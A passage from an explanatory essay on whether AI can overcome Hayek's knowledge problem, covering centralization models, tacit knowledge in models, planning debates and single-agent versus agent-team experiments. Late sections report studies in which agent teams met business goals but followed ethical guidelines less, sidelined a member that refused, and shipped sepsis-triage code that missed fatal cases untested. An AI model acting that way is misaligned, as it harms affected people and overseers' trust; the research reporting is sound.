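where k is a small positive number. The rule works if, for example, a rise in the price of one good always increases the demand for every other good. But in 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf constructed an economy with only three goods in which prices that adjust this way can go round in circles forever. This is a problem for the theory of markets as well as for planning, since economists often describe markets as following much the same rule.

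Cowen replied to Patel that the market doesn't solve for a general equilibrium, but only finds "something that gets us into the next day" without wealth falling or everyone quitting. He thought one of Hayek's great insights was that computing an equilibrium is the wrong way to think about the problem. Hayek did say in 1968 that an equilibrium never really exists, and he preferred to speak of order, which an economy can have to a greater or lesser degree.

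This is a convincing answer, but it applies to planners as much as to markets. If an economy can do well without solving the equations, a planner doesn't have to solve them either. Cowen said so himself, citing Singapore's public hospitals, which he thinks work because the people who run them care about doing a good job. So the difficulty of computing an equilibrium is a weak argument against a single controlling system, though the difficulty of gathering the facts remains.

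The economist Devereaux (2019) gives incomputability a much larger role in *Approaching the Singularity Behind the Veil of Incomputability*. She counts a phenomenon as computable only if a computer can emulate it faster than it happens, and she treats NP-hard problems as incomputable in practice. She also notes that the usual proofs that an equilibrium exists do not provide a way to construct one. From these and other arguments she concludes that no expert, "no matter how powerful", can see past the barriers of time and incomputability, and that collecting more data will not change this.

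Her standard is too strict for most purposes. An airline can set its fares well without emulating every traveler. Economists also often calculate approximate equilibria for simplified economies.

Devereaux's better argument is that standard theory assumes a fixed list of possible goods, while people keep inventing new ones that nobody could have listed beforehand. In 1990 a planner with perfect data about every existing product would have had no figures on the demand for smartphone apps, although a more intelligent system might have thought of the smartphone sooner. The companies in the market didn't have those figures either, so this is again a reason to try many things and not a special weakness of a single mind.

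### Does the argument apply to physics?

Hayek treated physics differently from economics. In the 1968 lecture, he contrasted competition, which uncovers particular and temporary circumstances, with science, which looks for general and permanent features of the world. As far as anyone can tell, the gravitational constant is the same in Lagos and Lima and doesn't change from week to week, so shopkeepers have no local knowledge of it that physicists lack.

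Physicists' knowledge is scattered in another sense: no one can read it all. By 1912 Einstein needed a geometry of curved spaces for his theory of gravity. Bernhard Riemann had laid its foundations in 1854, but Einstein didn't learn of it until his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, told him. A system that had read everything in print might have made the connection much sooner. In a field where people have written down most of what they know, a single system that can reason over all of it has an advantage over a community of specialists.

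It is therefore puzzling that Cowen called his doubt about uniting relativity and quantum mechanics "Hayekian". He may have been talking about intelligence rather than the universe. He used the word right after saying that intelligence doesn't work that way, and only then suggested that some problems may have no answer. He may have meant that discoveries come from many people who build on each other's work, so making one mind smarter adds less than one might expect.

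Polanyi made this case for science in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compared scientists to people working together on a jigsaw puzzle, each watching for a chance to add a piece to the part already completed. He argued that if one person directed the others, the group would achieve no more than that person could alone. *Science and The Sensory Order* (2010) extends Hayek's theory of the brain to science and treats scientific knowledge as more than the sum of what individual scientists contribute.

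This reading makes sense of Cowen's first sentence and is a plausible account of how science usually advances, but it doesn't support his suggestion about the universe. The pieces of a jigsaw puzzle fit together, and Polanyi wrote that scientists move toward "the joint discovery of a hidden system of things". On his view, the answer exists and many minds are a good way to find it. Patel's billions of copies of a model might find it too.

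*The Sensory Order* comes closer to Cowen's doubt about a "final layer". In it, Hayek wrote that science by nature never ends, and that nobody can unify all scientific knowledge into a single physical science. But his reason was that a complete account of the world as we perceive it would have to include a full explanation of our own minds. Physicists don't need such an explanation to combine two theories of matter and spacetime.

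The most charitable reading of the remark about the universe comes from Hayek's Nobel lecture. He observed that the physical sciences advanced quickly in areas where a few variables could explain events, and suggested that this may even be why we call those areas "physical". If so, physics succeeded partly because people found short laws for the parts of the world that have them and grouped those parts together. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that the remaining parts have short laws too.

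Quantum gravity might be one of the remaining parts. If infinitely many independent constants matter near the Planck energy, physicists would be in much the same position as Hayek's economists, who could write down the general form of the theory but could never fill in all the numbers. Cowen's remark would then be correct and recognizably Hayekian, but nobody knows whether the constants are independent. Even if they are, the resemblance would be incomplete, because a constant of nature would stay known once measured, whereas the price of tin is out of date within days.

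## Can AI gather dispersed and tacit knowledge?

Hayek knew of no way to put everyone's knowledge into one computer, but companies have since put a good deal of it into computers. Shops record every sale as it happens, call centers keep millions of conversations, and AI models can learn from such records without workers having to explain what they know. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask who should make decisions once knowledge is this easy to transfer. They expect powerful AI to move control away from people on the spot and toward the center, within companies and possibly in whole economies.

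### When headquarters should take over

The simplest version of the model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run the cafés of a small chain. The three parties first settle who owns the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what people in the neighborhood like to eat, and finally they divide the earnings. People put in less effort when they expect to keep little of what it earns, so the best form of ownership is the one that gives the parties the strongest incentives overall.

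Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the earnings using the Shapley value. Under this rule, each party receives the average of what it would add to the total if the parties arrived one at a time in random order. In half of the possible orders, a manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what the manager could earn alone. In one-sixth, the manager arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, the manager arrives last, and who owns what makes no difference.

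Let v be the value added by a little extra effort from a manager who runs a café together with headquarters. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more the same effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés. Local autonomy, α, is the share of v that the manager could get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, an improvement worth $100 with the chain's help is worth $20 to a manager working alone.

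If headquarters owns the cafés, a manager alone has nothing to work with, and the part of the manager's incentive that depends on ownership is λv/6. If the managers own the cafés, it is v/6 + αv/2. Central ownership gives the managers the stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. This is the model's first proposition. With α = 0.2, the condition requires λ to exceed 1.6, so joint direction must raise the value of a manager's effort by more than 60%.

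The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Even if λ were 1.4, central ownership of the cafés could still be better than ownership by the managers if headquarters' efforts mattered enough.

The second proposition covers Hayek's case. Suppose a café is useless without its manager's knowledge, and that this knowledge cannot leave the manager's head. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager is working with it, the other café adds nothing, because the person who knows how to run it is missing. Owning the cafés therefore doesn't change headquarters' incentives, but managers work harder when they own their cafés, so local ownership is always better. AI could change the assumption that the knowledge can't leave the manager's head. If headquarters can get a record or model of what the manager knows, it can own that knowledge along with the café, and the first proposition applies again.

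Headquarters also needs the capacity to use what it receives. With N managers and a headquarters that can process information about only K of the cafés, the third proposition gives a sufficient condition for central ownership when the managers are alike:

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

For ten managers with α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 6.2 if headquarters can handle two cafés, but only about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise this capacity, K, because models can read hundreds of pages at once and search far larger collections.

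The algebra is sound, but nobody has measured λ or α for a real company. AI could raise α as well, because knowledge can also travel from headquarters to local managers, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge. A café manager with a good AI might plan menus and bargain with suppliers as well as the head office does. If that raised α from 0.2 to 0.5, the threshold for two cafés would rise from 1.6 to 2.5. Central ownership can also be better overall while giving managers less reason to learn about their neighborhoods. The knowledge headquarters has already collected would then go out of date, and nobody would be eager to replace it.

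### Evidence from cookies and supermarkets

In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its shops with a program at headquarters that set when to mix the dough, which cookies to promote and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, who co-founded the company, said a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and in 1991 launched a system that generated each store's restocking orders. Managers at headquarters chose what every store would sell and in what quantity.

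Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that markets have become more concentrated. The four largest American retailers made less than 15% of the sector's sales in the 1970s and make over 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and firms that invested heavily in information technology grew more.

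Nearly all of this happened before modern language models existed. It is good evidence that easier access to information can move decisions to the center, but it doesn't show that AI can capture the knowledge that older software missed. The concentration figures are weaker evidence, because a large company can still leave decisions to its local managers, and retailers also grew for other reasons, such as cheap imports. In the one case where an AI was in charge, Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop in 2025, and the shop failed to make a profit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that the trends so far may be a poor guide to what more powerful AI will do.

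### What models learn from people at work

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) had already provided more direct evidence. It studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered questions by text chat. An assistant based on GPT-3 suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet have it.

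The assistant raised the number of issues that agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled agents gained about 30%, while the best became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. We would expect this pattern if the model had picked up the habits of good agents and passed them on. Agents who had used the assistant also kept some of their improvement when outages cut off its suggestions, so they had apparently learned something themselves. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the assistant also saved people from looking up technical information that somebody had already written down, and the company didn't assign early access at random.

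*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba. AI shortened the chats and raised customers' ratings, but the experiment detected no fall in the number of customers who had to try again. The results also suggest that the AI can disrupt the way the best agents work.

A model can suggest good replies without describing the skill behind them. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether a model could also put a skill into words. They used records of online math lessons with young children, each ending with a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. An earlier team had interviewed four expert tutors and turned the tutors' descriptions of what they do into three steps. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o and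 asked it to describe how the experts think.

They then recruited about 100 people who had never tutored math for each of five groups, and gave each group different guidance. Each person replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring.

| Guidance for the novices | Average score gap behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without the conversations | 0.48 |
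| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations, in exactly three steps | 0.46 |
| The experts' own account | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations, in any number of steps | −0.09 |

With the last kind of guidance, novices did about as well as the experts. The 0.52 difference between that guidance and the experts' own account is unlikely to be due to chance. The grading is a weakness, since GPT-4o may favor replies that follow advice it wrote itself, although Cho and colleagues found consistent results with other models. They didn't test whether children learned more from the better-scoring replies. Still, the experiment is good evidence that experts' behavior contains useful knowledge that they leave out in interviews, and that a model can recover some of it.

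The support agents and the tutors both worked by typing, so the text records captured nearly everything they saw and did. A nurse or a plumber leaves a much thinner record. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) makes a similar distinction between "networkers", who could work from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be present to look after something. Because networkers receive and send digital information, an AI could in principle learn any of their jobs from enough examples of what experts do. Myerson expects that, as a result, fewer people will direct larger organizations and more of everyone else will do caretaking work.

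### Knowledge that stays local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could keep decisions local. One is that models learn little about situations that rarely appear in their data. The customer-support study gives this some support, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains for moderately rare problems, which an individual agent has seldom met but which appear often enough in the system's data. Pooling records therefore helps with many rare cases, because a problem that one agent meets once in ten years will come up about 500 times a year among 5,000 agents. Pooling doesn't help with a problem that no agent has met before.

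People also have physical and social skills, such as folding laundry or reading a face, that machines had not matched in 2025. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this advantage to shrink. Communication delays will remain, because no signal travels faster than light. A message takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to avoid rocks on its own, however intelligent the controller on Earth is. On Earth, delay matters mainly in activities where milliseconds count, such as some kinds of trading and combat.

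Laws can keep decisions local even when central control would be cheaper. Privacy rules can stop a company from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or doctor. People may also want a human judge to pass sentence.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think such cases will cover a shrinking share of the economy. But they concede that local decisions may be better during turbulence and innovation, when quick reactions to local news are especially valuable. This is a bigger concession than it seems, because Hayek thought economic problems arise only when things change.

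### Does an AI have tacit knowledge?

Cowen told Patel that nobody yet understood what tacit knowledge means for an AI. He suggested that perhaps none of an AI's knowledge is tacit, by definition. Or GPT-4 might have had tacit knowledge because even its creators could not read how it worked, or what it had might not have been knowledge at all. He thought people would have to rethink the whole subject.

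Some of the confusion arises because a skill that people can't explain, such as riding a bicycle in Polanyi's example, is also one that nobody can copy out of their brains. An AI model, by contrast, stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, which its developers can copy exactly even though neither they nor the model can fully explain what the numbers do. So a company can codify a skill without anyone putting it into words. Copying matters more than explanation to Hayek's argument, because a planner can use a skill without understanding it.

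Models can also be wrong about their own methods, as people can. In 2025, Anthropic researchers looked inside a Claude model while it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. By Polanyi's standard this looks very much like tacit knowledge, since the model can do something it can't correctly describe.

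For decades, engineers tried to write down experts' knowledge as if-then rules, with disappointing results. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that the obstacle was the form of the rules rather than their number, because separate rules don't suit skills, which involve quantities that vary smoothly and affect one another. This seems too strong, because enough rules can approximate any smooth relationship. But covering every combination of ten quantities at 100 levels each would take 10²⁰ rules, so in practice the number of rules is a serious obstacle, which a neural network avoids. Experts' unstated knowledge can sometimes be written down, as in the tutoring experiment, where part of it fit into a short list of steps.

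### The 2026 dispute over planning

In August 2026, Martin Sandbu, a Financial Times commentator, argued that AI might do more than intensify capitalism. In the extract in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), he suggested that if AI fulfills even part of its promise, it could make a socialist planned economy realistic for the first time. In another passage, which the Property and Freedom Society (2026) quotes, he wrote that a super-AI with all the data that people's devices record about their transactions "would surely bury Hayek".

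*No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a post on the finance blog Streetwise Professor, replies that even this much data is a small fraction of what a planner would need. The data would not reveal how much income you would give up for more free time, which may change from day to day. Companies struggle to learn what their own employees know, even with accounts and bonuses to draw it out, so a planner for the whole economy should not expect it to be easy. The post also points out that Sandbu's AI would learn from transactions that would no longer happen if the AI allocated everything.

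Some transactions would remain under Lange's version of socialism. People would still spend their wages in shops, and a planner could see what they bought. But machines would have no market prices, as Mises argued. The planner could try to calculate a machine's worth from what it could produce in each factory, but the calculation would depend largely on the people running the factories.

In a reply that the Property and Freedom Society reproduced, the economist Saifedean Ammous argues that both sides have misidentified the problem, and that Mises was right and Hayek was not. He says planning fails because nobody owns the capital, so nobody gains from using it well or loses from wasting it. If so, planning would fail even in a perfectly legible economy. Ammous goes too far in concluding that a computer couldn't calculate costs. A planner that really knew everything could work out what a machine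 would produce in its next best use, which is the cost of using it. The point about incentives is more convincing, because an official who wastes a machine usually loses nothing.

Ammous also argues that Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of people because it and everyone it deals with own property. When Patel asked Cowen whether Amazon's logistics show that central planning works, Cowen gave a related answer, that Amazon is part of the market because it constantly makes contracts with others and has to survive competition. So Amazon's success shows that one organization can process an enormous amount of information, but Amazon does this in a market where other people's choices set the prices.

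### Judgment, and knowledge that choices create

Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* replied to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig before Sandbu's article appeared. Its main example is a bank manager who meets a business owner asking for more time to repay a loan. Something seems wrong to her, perhaps his posture or the rhythm of his speech, though she couldn't list the signs. The essay concedes that a model trained on video might detect the same signs, and that cars now drive themselves although Polanyi doubted that theory could replace a driver's skill. But it argues that the manager is interpreting a person, with her own reputation at stake, and that no amount of processing power can enable a model to do the same. It adds that any recording leaves out whatever people chose not to record.

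The point about recordings is the strongest, and it fits the evidence from support agents and tutors, whose work left unusually full records. The claim about interpretation is harder to accept. A bank could compare how often borrowers repaid the loans the manager approved with how often they repaid those a model would have approved. If the model did better, the bank would have little reason to care whether the model had interpreted anyone. Customer support also involves dealing with people, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often when agents had the AI's help.

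Cosmos Institute bases a further argument on a story by the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her teething child, then sees it is just a plastic container of marbles, which she could have made at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but lacked what Kirzner called alertness, the quality of noticing the opportunity. This is a good account of what entrepreneurs do, but it is a poor example to use against AI, because language models are good at connecting familiar facts that nobody has thought to combine, and they do it at very low cost.

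The essay also returns to Hayek's point that some facts don't exist until somebody acts. Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, launched the Walkman in 1979, although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People began to want one after they saw it. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), by the Dutch pension investor APG, makes the same point about the iPhone and calls it a limit on any algorithm. But APG admits that an AI could experiment too, and the Walkman was the decision of one executive who overruled everyone else in a large company.

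APG's better question is who would decide which experiments get money and which failures deserve another chance. A single planner with one method of judging ideas could reject the same good idea every time. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, likewise argues that people keep producing new knowledge as they work, so a model cannot collect it all at once. It makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and no relevant knowledge is hidden. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this view because it develops tools that let customers train their own models. But the exception helps explain why AI has advanced so far in mathematics without local knowledge.

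Most of these replies are objections to total planning, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict only more centralization. A commenter on the Cosmos Institute essay noticed this difference and compared society to an ant colony and a human body. Neither has a central planner, and individual cells do most of the work in both, but information is far more centralized in the body. AI could make an economy much more like the body without replacing its markets.

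### People who mislead the planner

A planner may also depend on people who have reasons to hide what they know. Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors a year, and its manager earns a bonus for beating the plan. The manager will report that it can make only 100, so that the target is easier to beat. HumanProgress, a website that promotes free markets, argues that incentives shape the data an AI receives, so a better algorithm may only process bad figures faster.

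A planner can sometimes design the bonus to reward honesty. The Soviet Union tried a scheme of this kind in the 1970s, which the economist Martin Weitzman analyzed. Suppose the manager receives 3 rubles for each tractor promised, plus 2 for each one above the promise, minus 5 for each one short of it. If the factory makes 120 tractors, its full capacity, the manager earns 360 rubles after promising 120, 340 after promising 100, and 320 after promising 140. The manager therefore earns the most by telling the truth, as long as the planner doesn't raise next year's quota for factories that have revealed their full capacity.

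An AI could check the manager's report against deliveries, electricity use and video of the factory floor. That would expose crude lies and make hiding capacity harder. But managers who knew what the system was checking could run idle machines to change the electricity readings, slow the work whenever the cameras were on, or use an AI of their own to find better ways to deceive it.

Electricity markets show how far central calculation can go when people keep supplying the information. As Streetwise Professor describes, American grid operators collect offers from power plants and bids from buyers, and a program decides which plants run at each place and time, sometimes every five minutes. The method resembles Lange and Lerner's proposal, and it coordinates a system too complicated to run by hand. But the operator still relies on what the participants tell it. During California's power crisis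 of 2000 and 2001, Enron's traders collected payments for relieving congestion on power lines without moving any power. A more capable system would probably have caught them sooner, though the traders would have had more capable systems too.

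## One reasoner, many copies or many different systems

When Cowen said the universe might not be legible, Patel answered with his own Hayekian argument. Billions of copies of a model, each with its own tacit knowledge and communicating with one another, might form a decentralized order far more powerful than people expect. If so, scattered knowledge is an obstacle only to a system that tries to hold all of it in one place, and AI could overcome it as markets do.

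Cowen agreed that such networks would be "super productive" but expected human behavior, law and regulation to be bottlenecks. He later said that at some point extra copies probably won't matter. He expected the quality of the best system to matter more, along with how well it fits into other systems that have their own bottlenecks.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose AIs can do 90% of the work of developing a drug, and the other 10% of the time goes to waiting for patients and regulators. If the copies do their part s times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

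1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

With s = 100 the project is about 9.2 times as fast, and with s = 1,000,000,000 it is only 10 times as fast.

Patel's argument was about research in general. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so each researcher achieves less. Nicholas Bloom and other economists have estimated that research productivity in the United States falls by about 5% a year. Patel reasoned that if the number of AIs grows faster than that, progress should continue well beyond what people could achieve in the same time. Cowen doubted the premise, because researchers' wages haven't fallen. But he also pointed out that China, India and South Korea have added much scientific talent without raising productivity growth, which he thought might be a worrying sign.

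Patel is probably right about mathematics, where many attempts can run at once and a computer can check them, but he is less likely to be right about drug trials. Neither he nor Cowen said whether billions of copies would be one mind or many, which depends on what the copies share.

### Weights, knowledge and goals

Imagine a company that runs a thousand grocery shops with copies of one AI model. The copies all have the same weights (the billions of numbers a model learns in training) and the same goal, to maximize the profit of the whole chain. But each copy reads only its own shop's sales, messages and camera pictures. When a customer tells the copy in shop 412 that the school next door will close for a week, that copy orders less milk, but the other 999 don't receive the information.

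The copies therefore share weights and a goal, but their knowledge stays local. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner called a group with one goal but different information a "team". Hayek's point about scattered facts still applies to a team, but the problem of dishonest managers mostly disappears. If the warehouse runs short of ice cream, the copy in an inland shop has no reason to exaggerate what it needs, because it gains nothing by taking ice cream from a shop on the beach. The copies could even use an internal price to divide the ice cream, since Hayek thought a planner would need such numbers too.

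Copies with the same weights don't necessarily share a goal. If the company told each copy to maximize the profit of its own shop, each would have a good reason to exaggerate.

Identical copies can also do worse as a group because they make the same choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents made separate requests for resources and could complete at most eight jobs between them. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 6.0 jobs with no number in their instructions, 5.1 when all nine agents were given the same number, and 7.25 when each was given a different number. Groups running on Gemini also reached 7.25 with different numbers, up from about 5. The agents requested the most popular resource about equally often whether their numbers matched or differed,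 so the different numbers helped by spreading the choices within each group. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice every time, regardless of what it was given.

Up-to-date knowledge is by far the hardest of the three things for copies to share. Suppose each of the chain's 1,000 shops produces five million tokens of records a day, or five billion in total. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reported in 2025 that the best models could consider up to about a million tokens at once. A copy at headquarters considering all the shops together would have room for only 1,000 tokens from each, or one part in 5,000. If it could consider a hundred times as many tokens, it would still see only one part in 50. Headquarters can ask any shop for details, but it has to know what to ask. If customers in thirty towns have started coughing, which may be the start of an epidemic, headquarters will miss it unless the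 daily summaries mention coughs.

The company can also train the model on every shop's records, which would put general lessons into the weights all the copies share. This works for facts that stay true for months, such as which cheeses sell well before Christmas, but not for the school closure, which is over before the next round of training.

Delay is a smaller problem for shops. A signal can cross half the world through optical fiber in about a tenth of a second, which is fast enough for ordering milk. But delay limits how unified any large computer can be, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that it matters even inside a chip. At three billion ticks a second, light travels only 10 centimeters between ticks, and it needs about 3,000 ticks to cross a data center 300 meters wide. Each part of a large AI system therefore works with slightly outdated information from the other parts.

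Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give another reason machines might leave decisions to other machines. Nobody can write instructions for every situation in advance, and more machines create more situations, so a local copy will sometimes need the authority to act on its own judgment.

So dispersed knowledge is an argument against one up-to-date pool of knowledge, but not against one model or one goal. The thousand copies would not be a unified reasoner, because no part of the system reasons over all of its knowledge. They might still look like a single, very well-informed competitor to a rival grocer.

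### Single agents against teams

If one agent usually did better than a team, that would be a reason to concentrate knowledge wherever possible. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig made a similar claim in 2025, that a single strong agent with good tools can outperform a team in many kinds of work. They cited two studies, but neither supports the claim strongly.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) mainly classified the ways in which teams of agents fail, and found 14 of them. That list doesn't show that a single agent would have done better. In *SFR-DeepResearch*, Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2025) trained a single agent to answer hard questions with a search engine, a page reader and a tool for running code. It did well for its size, scoring 28.7% on a difficult test, Humanity's Last Exam. But Nguyen and colleagues wrote that teams "can achieve greater performance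 and efficiency" in the workflows they are built for. Their single agent also had trouble keeping knowledge together, because when its memory filled up, it had to pick out what seemed important and delete the rest.

A much larger comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025), tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving single agents and teams the same tools and total computing budget. The best structure depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent could already do more than about 45% of a task correctly.

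Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to a "coordination tax". A single agent can look back at everything it has done, while a team has to compress its shared history into messages. Teams also amplified errors, by their measure 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work. Equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they also put teams at a disadvantage, because each member gets only a share. A company that cares more about the answer than the cost can give the team more. The statistical model behind these patterns explains only a little over a third of the variation in scores, though it picked the best structure for 87% of the cases held back to test it.

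In 2026 researchers began to ask whether teams also make different choices from single agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave consulting and programming jobs to teams and single agents. They based the ten consulting jobs on cases in which American regulators had punished companies, such as a bank that raised its profits through discriminatory lending. Teams met the business goals better but followed the developer's ethical guidelines less well. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher excluding cases in which an agent refused the job. When one member of a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on.

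Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one of their tests, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. The agents couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them would mean treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445.

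In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager divided it among eight programmers, all running on the same model. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. The gap evidently doesn't shrink consistently as models improve.

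Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Each programmer finished its own part, and often nobody ran the complete program to see whether patients would die. On average across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's code.

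This is good evidence that shared weights and a shared goal don't make a team behave like one reasoner, but it has some weaknesses. Another Claude model judged which agents had noticed what, and it knew how each run had turned out, although it had to support each judgment with a quotation. The researchers used only Claude models and chose tasks on which teams were already known to do worse. On the news task, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well. Safety and cost were in direct conflict, so a team that caught fewer cases also saved more money. Such a team made a worse choice by the single agent's standard, but it wasn't less capable.

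Agents that serve different people don't share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with a team of agents that each served one user and could message each other. The users had to share something scarce: a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a clinic's full calendar, or a group order for food or travel. The scores below are percentages of the best possible result.

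| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, each patient's facts in one call | 83.3 | 71.1 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 84.6 | 70.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |

In the group orders, the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

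The failures had different causes. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four members to sixteen. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always received the request but had read it in only 47% to 67% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts succeeded on a second try, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block. In the clinic, when the facts were spread out, Opus 5's teams failed to get some patients an appointment in time, even though at least one agent had every relevant fact for 80% of those patients. Talking could even do harm, as Opus 5's agents succeeded 81% of the time when they couldn't send messages and relied on shared patient notes, compared with 69.5%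 when they could send messages.

Hayek's problem was getting the facts to the person who decides. In these experiments, the agents often had the facts but failed to act on them. Better instructions fixed much of this, so it looks more like a correctable failure than a fundamental limit. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents not to put off urgent patients, to act on what they heard from other callers, and to book before ending the call, Opus 5's teams succeeded with 95% of patients, compared with the coordinator's original 84%. Teams of four and eight also beat the coordinator on the computing budget when a team lead ranked jobs by value, but teams of sixteen did not.

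Neither result shows that teams are better, because the coordinators didn't get the same help. But the coordinators also had an advantage that they would lose in a real economy. They served a few dozen people at most, so everything those people said could fit in one agent's memory. With a million users, even the coordinators would have to work from summaries.

Separate agents and single systems also fail in different ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies failures that arise only when agents serve different people or keep private information. Other failures, such as losing the history of a shared conversation, require a shared process, so they don't arise when each agent keeps its own records.

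Large teams of agents have done some of the most impressive work in AI. Paliskara and colleagues note that OpenAI used a large number of agents together for its Navier–Stokes result. Mathematics suits teams unusually well because agents can divide a proof into many small claims and a program such as Lean can check each one, so no agent has to trust another's summary. Fewer checks of this kind are available when running a hospital or a chain of shops.

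### Will advanced AI be plural?

Some writers think the idea of a single superintelligence rests on a misunderstanding of what intelligence is. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that the idea comes from 1990s science fiction. They see language models as a social technology that, like markets and bureaucracies, reorganizes relations among people. Someone who asks a model for advice is indirectly dealing with the thousands of people whose writing it learned from, though the model hides them from view. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI's effects to be messy and varied, as those of the Industrial Revolution were. They think it is a basic mistake to treat today's models as early versions of agents with motives of their own.

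They are right about where much of a model's knowledge comes from, but their conclusion about agents doesn't follow. A bureaucracy is also a social technology, and it can pursue a goal for decades. They also describe models as producing text that loosely approximates human reasoning, which is hard to defend now that the best models do research calculations as well as specialist physicists.

In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), the economist Glen Weyl, Divya Siddarth and several others made a related argument. They objected to the goal of building autonomous machines that outperform people, partly because they regard intelligence as social and relational. They wanted developers to build tools that help people cooperate, and they worried that autonomous systems would concentrate power in a small engineering elite. This is mostly an argument about what people should build. It gives some reason to think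 that a machine cut off from society would learn less, but the company with a thousand shops isn't cut off, because it hears from customers all day.

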